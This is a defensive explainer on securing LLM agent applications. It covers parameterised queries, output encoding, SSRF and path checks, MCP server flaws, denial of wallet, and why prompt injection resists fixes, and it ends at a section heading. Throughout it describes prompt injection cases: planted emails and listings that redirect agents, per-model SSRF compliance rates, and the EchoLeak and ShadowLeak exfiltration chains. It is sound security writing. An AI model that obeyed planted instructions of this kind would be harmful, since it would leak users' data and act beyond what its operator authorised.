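# Application security and denial-of-service defence for LLM agents

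## What is an LLM agent application, and what did security practice look like before it?

An LLM agent application is software in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and produces text, chooses what the software does next. Ordinary program code carries out the chosen action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Most agents are otherwise ordinary web applications, with a public address, a database and servers that cost money to run.

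Most of the security controls that web developers already use still apply to agents, but ordinary code has to enforce them. Developers can't rely on the model to do so, because it reads text written by strangers and may follow instructions in it. An attack can also cost the operator more, because one message to an agent can set off a long series of paid model calls, while an ordinary web page costs almost nothing to serve.

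The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that organisations should secure within their existing frameworks. The agencies want familiar measures, including strong authentication and limits on request rates, in place before any agent goes live. They advise organisations, however, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

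Many useful agents would fail that test. One example is a support chat for an online shop, which we will call the shop agent. Anyone on the internet can open the chat. The agent can look up orders in the shop's database, fetch web pages such as a courier's tracking page, read emails that customers send to the support address, and issue refunds. Only the refunds move money, but the other abilities are also useful to an attacker because they bring strangers' text into the system and give the agent access to customers' data.

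### One step of the agent loop

An LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to a common short definition that *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes from the programmer Simon Willison. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query or a refund. The code that runs the loop is the host, which many papers call the "harness". Suppose a customer tells the shop agent that her teapot arrived broken and she wants her money back.

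1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new message.
2. The host sends the context to the model, usually over the network to a company that runs the model as a service.
3. The model produces text. Here the text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format: look up this order number.
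4. The host reads the tool call, decides whether to allow it, and runs the database query.
5. The host appends the query's result to the context and returns to step 2.

On the next pass the model may propose a refund. On the pass after that it may reply without a tool call, and the host then shows the reply to the customer and stops. Each pass is called a step, and all the steps from the customer's message to the final answer make up a run.

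Only the third item in that list belongs to the model. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the developer's description of a tool and the results of using it, but not the tool's code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also distinguishes between the LLM, the code around it, and the agent that the two make together.

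The host therefore controls both what reaches the model and what the model's output can do. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) treats these as the host's two functions. The first builds the context, and the second turns the model's text into an operation, which it may block or ask a person to confirm. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) places permission checks, policy rules and argument validation at this second point. If the model proposes a £4,000 refund on a £40 teapot, the proposal is still only text, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject it.

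That arrangement has gaps. Some of Anthropic's tools, including web search and web fetch, run on its own servers and have usually finished by the time the developer's code receives the response. If the shop agent fetched pages this way, a check in the shop's host would usually come too late to stop a fetch. Many agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, to connect to tool servers that other people wrote. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, and that tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

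The choice of host matters a good deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a 50-task coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one host and 12% in another. Those scores represent one and six successes, so the sixfold ratio is shaky, but the difference shows why testing a model alone reveals little about the agent built on it. The paper also places much of an agent's attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to get in, in the host.

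In an ordinary web shop, a developer writes the sequence of operations in advance. When a customer presses the refund button, the server runs the same refund code each time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's sequence of tool calls instead emerges while the agent runs, from a context that includes untrusted data. Nobody at the shop can therefore list in advance every path its agent will take.

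### The controls that web applications already had

Web developers spent about three decades working out how to let strangers use a program without letting them misuse it. Their first group of controls covers identity and permission. Authentication establishes who is making a request, typically with a password or a signed token. Authorisation determines whether that person may do what the request asks. If a shop checks that a customer is logged in but not that she owns the order she requests, she can see another customer's address by changing the order number in a link. Least privilege limits the damage when either check fails by giving each component only the access it needs. For example, the program that displays orders should not be able to delete them.

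Failures of this kind remain the leading problem in ordinary software. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a periodic ranking by the community software security project OWASP, puts broken access control first. On average, 3.73% of tested applications had at least one weakness in that category. The ranking draws on test data for more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP warns that such data mostly covers what automated tests can find, so it takes two of the ten categories from a survey of practitioners.

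Another group of controls keeps data from being run as commands. Input validation rejects anything that does not have the expected form, so a field for an order number accepts only digits. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, which can occur when a program pastes a customer's text into a command written in SQL, the language of most databases. If the text contains SQL, the database executes it. A parameterised query sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains. Output encoding does a similar job for the browser. It prevents cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves a script in a product review, for example, and other customers' browsers run it. The shop converts the characters that mark code into forms that the browser only displays. OWASP ranks injection fifth, and notes that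 cross-site scripting is frequent but low in impact, while SQL injection is rarer and more serious.

The remaining controls filter incoming requests or record activity. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests and blocks those that match its rules. Rate limiting caps how many requests one source may make in a given time. Logging records who did what, so that people can notice an attack or reconstruct it afterwards. OWASP warns that "Great logging with no alerting is of minimal value", so a person or an alarm must monitor the logs.

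All of these clearly apply to the shop agent. The chat should require a login before it discusses anyone's order, the tool that looks up orders should use parameterised queries, and the page that displays the agent's replies should encode them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case, in which every mistake would have been familiar to a security reviewer in 2010. An organisation sets up an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked once and stored, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

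Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap more broadly in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They matched OWASP's separate list of ten risks for LLM applications against the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. Every risk except misinformation had at least one match. A match shows that a risk resembles a catalogued flaw, but the old remedy may not work against it. One of the entries matching prompt injection is recent and describes the LLM weakness itself. Singh and colleagues also observe that surveys of traditional web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parties who deserve different degrees of trust. The shop agent's context has no such boundary, because the shop's instructions and a stranger's email arrive as one stretch of text.

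### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The attacker can type the text into the chat, which is direct injection, or plant it where the agent will come across it, which is indirect injection. *GreyZone* (2026) lists messages, documents and tool responses as places where text can be planted. Suppose a customer's email to the shop ends by asking any assistant reading it to answer in rhyme. If the shop agent opens the email and writes its next reply in rhyme, the injection has worked.

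A poem does no harm, but an instruction to issue a refund could reach the agent the same way. As *GreyZone* explains, whether it succeeded would depend on how the agent interprets the text and on the controls that its environment enforces. Because of how models process text, developers have not found a way to rule out failures of interpretation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) starts from the premise that agents may always remain susceptible, so a defence that depends on the model's own compliance rests on "a moving floor". The paper therefore assumes that the attacker fully controls the model's output and examines whether the checks on identity and permission still contain the damage. This assumption is harsh, since current models do resist many injections, but it is sensible for any system that pays out money.

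Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) observe in *AgentCap* that agents commonly merge two decisions that security systems keep apart: which action to take, and whether anyone has authorised it. If the shop agent has a standing right to refund any order, anyone who persuades the model can use that right. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which concerns coding agents, the host treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against authority stored outside the conversation. In the shop, the host would look up which customer has logged in and whether the order belongs to her, and would ignore any claims about this from the model or the email.

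Web developers have long checked the data that browsers send. An online shop's server checks a submitted form, even though the shop designed the form, because the customer's machine may have altered it. An agent application should check the LLM's tool calls for much the same reason.

### Denial of service

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack makes a service unusable by exhausting its resources. In a distributed (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines, often ones the attacker has taken over, so the source is hard to block. *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), by the US cyber security agency CISA and partners including the FBI, sorts DDoS attacks into three kinds, which attackers can combine.

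Volume attacks send more traffic than the target's connection can carry. Some attackers increase their traffic by reflection, sending small requests to badly configured servers that then send much larger responses to the victim. Protocol attacks exploit the rules by which machines connect, at layers 3 and 4 of the network. For example, an attacker may start thousands of connections without completing any, until the server has no room for real customers. Application-layer attacks, at layer 7, send requests that look normal but take the application a lot of work to answer.

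Application-layer attacks usually require the fewest resources from the attacker. Filling a victim's connection takes bandwidth on the same scale, either the attacker's own or that of other people's servers. Exhausting an application takes only requests that need more computing to answer than to send, such as a search of a shop's entire catalogue with every filter switched on. These requests are also harder to filter out. CISA suggests that a victim of a network flood ask its internet provider to discard traffic by port and packet size, but application-layer requests arrive on the same port as customers' requests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes a similar point in a security guide for generative AI applications, and adds that such requests exhaust computing capacity fastest when the application runs a model to answer them. AWS sells defences against these attacks, but the argument follows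 from how the applications work.

An agent widens the gap between what it costs to send a request and what it costs to answer one. Bolin writes that a coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single exchange with its user, and each model call carries a longer context than the last, so the bill can rise faster than the number of steps. A visitor to the shop agent pays nothing for these calls. He can use them to slow the service for other customers, or to drain the shop's account with the model provider while the service keeps running normally. The second attack is called denial of wallet.

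An agent system can also run short of resources without an attacker. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a group of cooperating agents in which a small coordination flaw makes them replan and pass half-defined subtasks back and forth, adding tool calls and messages until resources run short.

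## Which ordinary web vulnerabilities appear in agents, and do the old fixes work?

Nearly all the familiar web vulnerabilities appear in agents, and most of the old fixes still work if developers apply them to what the model writes as well as to what customers type. The fixes fail mainly where the model writes an entire command, because the classical injection fixes were designed for cases where a developer writes the command and an outsider supplies only a value inside it.

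In the shop agent, the model turns a customer's sentence into an order number, a web address or a reply, which an ordinary component then uses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, traced this route for eight classes of web vulnerability. They concluded that the model usually doesn't create the flaw but passes an attacker's influence on to a database, browser or parser that already trusted its input too much. All model output, not only tool calls, is therefore untrusted input to whatever uses it. OWASP calls the failure to treat it that way improper output handling.

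The model writes the SQL inside the shop's own system, so the check has to come after the model. A web application firewall at the entrance can't make this check, because a visitor who asks in plain English for every customer's address sends no SQL to match. AWS's *Network perimeter security protections for generative AI* accordingly treats the firewall as a control on who and what reaches the model, and leaves safe handling of the model's output to the application.

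### The database

Suppose the developer gives the shop agent a tool that takes an order number. The host puts the number into a query that the developer wrote in advance:

```
SELECT item, status, delivery_date
FROM orders
WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies only the order number, and the host fills in the customer's identity from her login session. If an attacker gets the model to send SQL as the order number, the database finds no such order, so the parameterised query still prevents SQL injection.

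Checking that the customer owns the record matters just as much as parameterising the query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case, published in November 2025, of a public chatbot that looked up any order whose number a visitor gave it. It disclosed other customers' email addresses and delivery details, and the order numbers followed an easily guessed pattern. The leak involved no SQL injection, so a parameterised query without an ownership check would have exposed the same records.

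Customers also ask things that the developer didn't foresee, such as how much they spent on tea last year. To answer them, the developer might give the agent a more general tool that accepts any SQL the model writes. Parameters can't protect this tool, because they fill blanks in a fixed command, and here the whole command is untrusted. Escaping doesn't help either, because a query that lists every customer's address is valid SQL with nothing in it to escape.

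Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested the database chatbot design that LangChain, a popular framework for LLM applications, shipped at the time. LangChain sent the model the user's question and a description of the database, ran whatever query the model returned, and gave the model the results to phrase as an answer. The test site was a job board, and the chatbot's database account could read and change everything. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times against GPT-3.5. With LangChain's default instructions, a visitor could delete a table, alter a record or read the users' details every time.

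When the model's instructions prohibited certain queries, attacks designed to get round those restrictions also succeeded every time. Two further attacks planted text in the database through an ordinary web form. In one, an innocent user asked about job listings, and the agent read a poisoned listing and changed another user's email address before answering.

Those models are three years old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on newer ones, though they did not refine the prompts. The success rates are therefore out of date. The design is still dangerous, because one successful attack exposes whatever the database account can read.

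The defences that Pedro and colleagues tried hold up better. They added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application, loaded it with about two million reviews, and repeated the attacks with four defences:

- A database role that could only read stopped the attacks that deleted or altered records. It did nothing to stop a visitor reading other people's.
- A small program rewrote each query so that any mention of a protected table covered only the current user's rows. This stopped the data theft and added 1.87 milliseconds on average.
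- Loading the user's own data into the context in advance also stopped the theft, since the agent no longer had to query for it, but the extra text costs tokens on every call.
- A second model screened query results for planted instructions. It caught both planted attacks, but an attacker may be able to fool the second model too.

Only the screening model helped against planted text that made the chatbot tell users there were no jobs. SQL defences could not have helped, because the database correctly returned a record that contained false information.

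For the shop agent, this suggests using pre-written queries for everything that customers commonly ask. If the shop also wants to allow free-form questions, it should run the model's SQL under a read-only role with access to only the necessary tables, and add row-level rules. PostgreSQL has supported row-level policies since 2016, although Pedro and colleagues, who used it, treat database permissions as applying only to whole tables. A policy attaches a condition to a table, so that even a query for all orders returns only the current customer's. The policy has to identify the customer from something that the model's SQL can't change, because if it relies on a session setting that any query may change, the model can switch customers. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also propose having the host parse each query and reject any that touches an unlisted table or attempts a destructive operation.

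### The browser

The agent's reply ends up in a web page, which makes cross-site scripting possible. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on DeepSeek's chat site in 2024. He got the model to produce HTML containing a script. The chat page ran the script, which could read the token that kept the user logged in. The flaw was in the page, which would have been just as vulnerable to HTML from any other source.

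An attack that users can perform only on themselves can still affect employees, because shops keep chat transcripts. If an employee in the returns department opened a transcript containing the script, the script would run with that employee's access.

Output encoding stops this completely, whether a person or a model wrote the text, but it complicates formatting. Chat replies usually contain bold text, lists and links, written in a simple notation called Markdown that the page converts into HTML. If the page encoded everything, customers would see the raw symbols. Developers usually convert the reply and then pass it through a sanitiser, a library that keeps only the elements on a short list of permitted ones.

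Links and images are generally on that list, and both can leak data without any script. A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request sends the full URL to the image's server. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the shop agent to include an image from the attacker's server with the customer's home address at the end of its URL, the attacker can read that address in his server's logs without the customer clicking anything.

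Web developers already have a tool for this too, the content security policy, which is a header sent with the page that lists the servers from which the browser may load content. With a strict list, the browser never requests the attacker's image. The policy doesn't cover links that the customer clicks, so the host should also remove links to sites that the shop has no reason to mention.

### Web addresses that the server fetches

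In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to request an address that the outsider can't reach. The shop's server sits inside the shop's network, which may have an administration page with no password because whoever set it up assumed only staff could open it. A rented cloud machine often also has a metadata service, an internal address where programs on the machine can get temporary credentials. The shop agent fetches couriers' tracking pages, and an attacker wants it to fetch one of these internal addresses instead.

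To test how easily models go along with this, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a mock concert site called TicketOracle. Its agent had a single tool, which could fetch any address, and its admin interface accepted requests only from the machine the agent ran on. In April 2026, they tried four attacks through the chat, running each one ten times on each of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 trials, DeepSeek R1 in 37 and Qwen3 Coder in 36. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused two of the attacks every time, but in all ten trials of another it called an address that changed or deleted data. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied.

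The zero success rates are encouraging, but they don't show that the models are secure against these attacks. All ten trials of an attack took place in one conversation, so they weren't independent, and the researchers did not adapt their prompts to the models that resisted. Even if an attack failed in ten independent trials, its true success rate could still be about one in four.

The researchers then wrote a list of permitted addresses into the model's instructions, which stopped all the direct attacks. They also planted a concert review falsely saying that the list had changed. Llama followed it in all ten trials, compared with six out of ten for a planted review when the instructions had no list. GPT-oss 120B followed the review in five trials without the list and in none with it, and the other five models never followed either review. The rise for Llama may be due to chance or to the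 extra text written to defeat the list. Either way, the list was only more text in the context and did not protect Llama.

A list in the host's code does not have this weakness. The shop agent needs to supply only a courier's name and a tracking number, and the host can build the address from them. The classical fix therefore still works fully for an agent with known destinations.

Defences against server-side request forgery only partly work if the agent has to follow whatever links it finds. The host can still reject internal addresses, but it has to repeat the check on every redirect. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless public address during the check and to an internal one moments later. The host should connect to the exact address it checked, and a firewall on outgoing traffic should block internal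 destinations in case the host's check fails. Neither measure distinguishes a legitimate public site from an attacker's, so a request can still send data to an attacker.

Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and reports this flaw in one of them, epwforge, in *Exposed by Design*. Its document tool fetched any address it received. A request for the cloud metadata service took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. Padilla infers that cloud credentials were within reach. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but he retrieved no content to confirm that credentials were accessible. The maintainer fixed the flaw with a list of approved domains.

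Server-side request forgery can happen without the model's involvement. When an MCP client logs in to a server, it may fetch addresses supplied by that server to find out where to authenticate. *MCP-38* points out that a malicious server can supply internal addresses.

### Shells and code interpreters

A shell is the program that interprets typed commands. Command injection happens when an application puts untrusted text into a command line and the shell treats part of that text as another command. The classical fix is to launch the intended program directly, without a shell, and pass each argument separately, much as a parameterised query keeps the value apart from the command.

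Many agent tools are thin wrappers around command-line programs, so checking the arguments they pass matters a great deal. One example is Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control system. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports that the server's tools for comparing and switching versions passed arguments to Git unchecked (CVE-2025-68144). An attacker could plant text that influenced the model's choice of arguments, and anything that ran would have had the server's access to the developer's files. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2025.12.17 by sanitising the arguments.

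He and colleagues conclude that such wrappers should avoid the shell entirely. That is good advice but may not be enough here, because the catalogue entry is titled "argument injection". Git, like many command-line programs, reads a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, even with no shell involved. The server therefore also has to reject such values, or check that each one names an existing version.

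Many MCP servers run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders can't connect to them, but an attacker can reach them through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how Snyk Labs, a security research group, demonstrated this on a server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud (CVE-2025-5277). An attacker plants text in a code repository, and the developer's assistant reads it while working on something else. The assistant then adds the attacker's command to an ordinary request, and the vulnerable server runs both.

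Some applications run the model's code on purpose. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write a program and then running it. As with the tool that accepts any SQL, the whole output is the command, so there is no value to separate from it. The developer has to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

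Frameworks have often run such code without one. Tong Liu and colleagues traced paths from user input, through a model, to functions that execute code. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, Liu's team reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites what appears to be an earlier count from the same research, which also covered 51 finished applications. Attackers could run code on the servers of 16 of them, and a 17th was open to SQL injection.

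Text can also become code before any agent runs. Orval is a tool that generates programs, including MCP code, from descriptions of web services. He and colleagues explain that Orval pasted a description's summary text straight into the generated program (CVE-2026-22785), so a hostile description could run code on the developer's machine. Version 7.18.0 sanitises that text. They advise using 8.0.2 or later, which also fixes another Orval flaw in their dataset.

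### Files

In path traversal, a program that should open files only in one folder accepts a path that leads outside it. Anthropic's Git server had this flaw too. Its operator could restrict it to a single repository, but the server did not properly check the repository named in each call against that restriction (CVE-2025-68145). The same December release fixed it.

The program should resolve the path to its final form, following any symbolic links, before checking that it lies inside the permitted folder. If the program checks the path as the caller wrote it, a different spelling may pass the check and still lead outside the folder.

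This fix works fully for agents, because ordinary code can determine exactly whether a path is inside a folder. The check can't detect when the agent chooses the wrong file within that folder. If the shop agent stored photographs of broken teapots, the host should keep a separate folder for each customer and use the customer's login to select it, just as it uses the login for the order query.

### Flaws that need no trick on the model

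An attacker who can call a tool server directly does not need to manipulate a model. Padilla searched eleven sources for MCP servers on the public internet, confirmed 640 and tested 414. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for a service to grant limited access to known users. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, which overstates the result because some used a fixed token or key. By a stricter measure, 106 of 464 servers (23%) in one of his four scans offered tools without requiring a credential. He excluded servers that refused every probe, so the tested group probably overrepresents open servers.

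Across the 640 servers, Padilla still counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run shell commands for anyone who connected. He attributes this to MCP's history. The protocol began as a way to connect programs on one machine, where the operating system decides who may connect, and later versions that work over the internet did not require authentication. Requiring a login fixes this, as it would for any web service.

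A server that listens only on the developer's machine needs protection too. Until version 1.24.0, the official MCP TypeScript SDK left its defence against DNS rebinding off (CVE-2025-66414), so a malicious web page in the developer's browser could reach a local server. In Dive, a desktop program for managing MCP servers, clicking a crafted link could add an attacker's server to the user's list without adequate confirmation (CVE-2026-23523). Version 0.13.0 asks for stronger confirmation.

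In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the user's browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The site accepts the request because the browser sends the user's credentials with it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian devised, by analogy with documented attacks, a version that targets an assistant's long-term memory, but they did not test it. The forged request stores false payment details that the model may use much later. The long-established defence, which is to require an unpredictable token with each change, would stop the forged request.

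Vulnerable dependencies spread all of these problems. A flaw in the TypeScript kit affects every project built on it, including those whose own code is sound. Another flaw in the kit made it process certain crafted text so slowly that the server could stall (CVE-2026-0621). Unsafe deserialisation is also common in this software. It occurs when a program turns stored data back into live objects and may run code hidden in the data. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) found 28 cases that arose while loading a model. An operator needs to list the components in use, automatically check that list against new disclosures, and install updates.

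The remaining vulnerabilities are leaked secrets. One MCP toolkit, Arcade, had a shared secret written into its code (CVE-2025-66454), where anybody with the code could read it. Padilla's scan flagged 18 servers for exposing tokens or other internal details, for example in error messages. Agents can also leak secrets through the model, which may repeat anything in its context. A developer who would never put a database password in a web page might still put one in the agent's instructions. The host should hold the credentials and use them when it runs a tool, so the model never receives them.

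He and colleagues recommend that servers log every tool call with its full arguments. If an argument contains a token or a customer's address, the server should mask that value before logging the call, so that the log doesn't store secrets.

### How common are these flaws?

Several groups have counted vulnerabilities in LLM software. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that mention LLM components, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. He and colleagues found 119 catalogue entries mentioning MCP, but the abbreviation is also used in chip packaging and industrial control, and they kept the 24 that concerned the protocol.

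| Study | Sample | Command injection | Path traversal | Request forgery | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 24 MCP vulnerabilities | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 53 MCP server vulnerabilities | 27 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories | 22 and 19, under two related labels | 18 | not in the top ten | 11 |
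| Padilla | 414 live MCP servers | 38, including SQL injection | 24, with other misuse of resource addresses | 29 | counted under command injection |

Command injection ranks first in each row of the table. He et al. trace 18 of their 24 cases to poor input validation. The 53-case study finds that most flaws are triggered when an agent calls a tool, so tool arguments are a sensible place to start checking.

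The counts don't show how likely a particular server is to be vulnerable. Published flaws reflect where researchers have looked, and two of the samples draw on the same recent pool of MCP disclosures. Padilla tested live servers, but his figures for each vulnerability type come from automated tests whose accuracy he hasn't yet measured. He verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand, working alone. His 29 cases of request forgery amount to 7% of the servers tested, well below the "up to 30%" that *MCP-38* repeats from an industry analysis.

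Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding flaw specific to LLM systems. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* similarly classed 431 of 529 vulnerabilities (81.5%) as traditional. That share may be an underestimate, because the study counted the 28 cases of unsafe deserialisation as LLM-specific. Counting them as traditional would raise it to 87%.

Labels for coding flaws describe only where the code broke, however, so Shifat and colleagues read a random 100 of the advisories and relabelled them using OWASP's list for LLM applications. They assigned 44 to the supply chain, 20 to agents with excessive freedom to act and 18 to prompt injection, with some advisories under several headings. GitHub's advisories have no field that records whether an attack passed through a model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates the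 116 vulnerabilities in its dataset into flaws with a model in the loop and flaws in the surrounding software. An operator reading an ordinary advisory has to work this out alone to judge how urgent the update is, because an attack that passes through the model may still expose a server that no outsider can connect to.

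## Why can prompt injection not be fixed the way SQL injection was?

Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection because a database can take its commands and its data separately. A language model takes both as one stretch of text, so no equivalent fix exists inside the model. Developers can build the separation into the code around the model, but agents built that way complete fewer tasks, and planted text can still mislead them in smaller ways.

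### Commands and data

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the database settles which operations to perform on which tables before it fills in the customer's text. The text therefore can't add an operation, and the developer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

A model has no stage that parses instructions separately from data. It processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Model companies add markers that show where each part of the context begins, and they train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. However, the markers are tokens too, and training makes a model likely, but not certain, to follow that priority.

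In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with an LLM they can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

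Some writers still defend the comparison with SQL injection. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains that he called the attack "prompt injection" because both result from developers joining trusted and untrusted text. He also argues that if defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into websites almost at once, and he sees no reason to accept that failure rate for prompt injection. The NCSC had earlier suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

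David C and Willison disagree less than this suggests. David C mainly objects to web developers inferring from the comparison that a fix like the parameterised query must be available. He draws on the history of SQL injection himself. By the time those attacks peaked, around 2010, many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and a decade of breaches followed before safer defaults became normal. He fears that companies are now adding LLMs to their applications in the same way.

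### Filters and AI firewalls

Since the model can't separate instructions from data, many operators try to catch planted instructions before the model reads them. A web application firewall does this with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Signatures can match SQL injection because the attack must contain SQL that the database will accept. A planted instruction can use any language and any wording, and David C warns that attackers have endless ways to rephrase one. A firewall in front of the shop's website also misses much of the dangerous text, because the agent fetches the courier's page itself and customers' emails arrive through the mail server.

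Vendors also sell filters, often called "AI firewalls", that use a model to judge what a text means. Rewording an attack is less likely to be enough to get past these. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that the attacker has to deceive both the filter and the agent's own model. This makes attacks harder, but the filter is still a model reading the attacker's text, so it can't guarantee protection.

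Some malicious requests can't be identified from the text alone. "Please refund this to my new card" is a normal request from a shop's customer, but a thief would write the same thing. Telling them apart requires knowing who sent the message and what that person is allowed to do. A filter that blocked every such request would turn away honest customers.

Even a small miss rate adds up, because attackers can try again. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to the defence they faced could bypass recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against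 Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the number of bypassed defences at 12.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested how well the models themselves resist these attacks. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no model resisted every attack. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

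Filters are still worth running, because they stop crude attacks with little effort and the blocked attempts leave a record. David C expects most attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that a vendor claims will stop prompt injection.

### EchoLeak

One attack on a widely used product got past both a model-based filter and two ordinary web defences. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker had no account and only needed to send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

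1. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for planted instructions. It missed this email, which read like an ordinary request to its human recipient.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about confidential work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The planted text led it to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. A filter was supposed to remove outside links, but it missed one of the ways of writing them in Markdown.
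3. The address was for an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it without a click. The page's content security policy blocked unknown servers, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The request went to Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

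A stricter content security policy would have broken the attack chain. Microsoft's policy blocked unknown servers, but it permitted a Teams service that would forward requests anywhere. Microsoft could have taken that service off the list or made it refuse unlisted addresses, which is the standard defence against server-side request forgery. Reddy and Gujral also expect that a strict policy or a list of permitted addresses would have stopped the leak, but that labelling outside text in the context would not have. They ran no experiments, but the reasoning about the policy doesn't depend on how any model behaves.

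Such a policy doesn't cover links that people click, so the link filter mattered too. It should have checked links after the page converted the Markdown, because by then every notation would have become the same kind of link.

Browser controls can't help when the agent itself makes the outgoing request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A planted email led the agent to search a user's Gmail inbox and then visit a web address containing what it had found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring could miss it. Stopping that leak requires limits on where the agent's servers may connect.

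### Design patterns that keep planted text away from decisions

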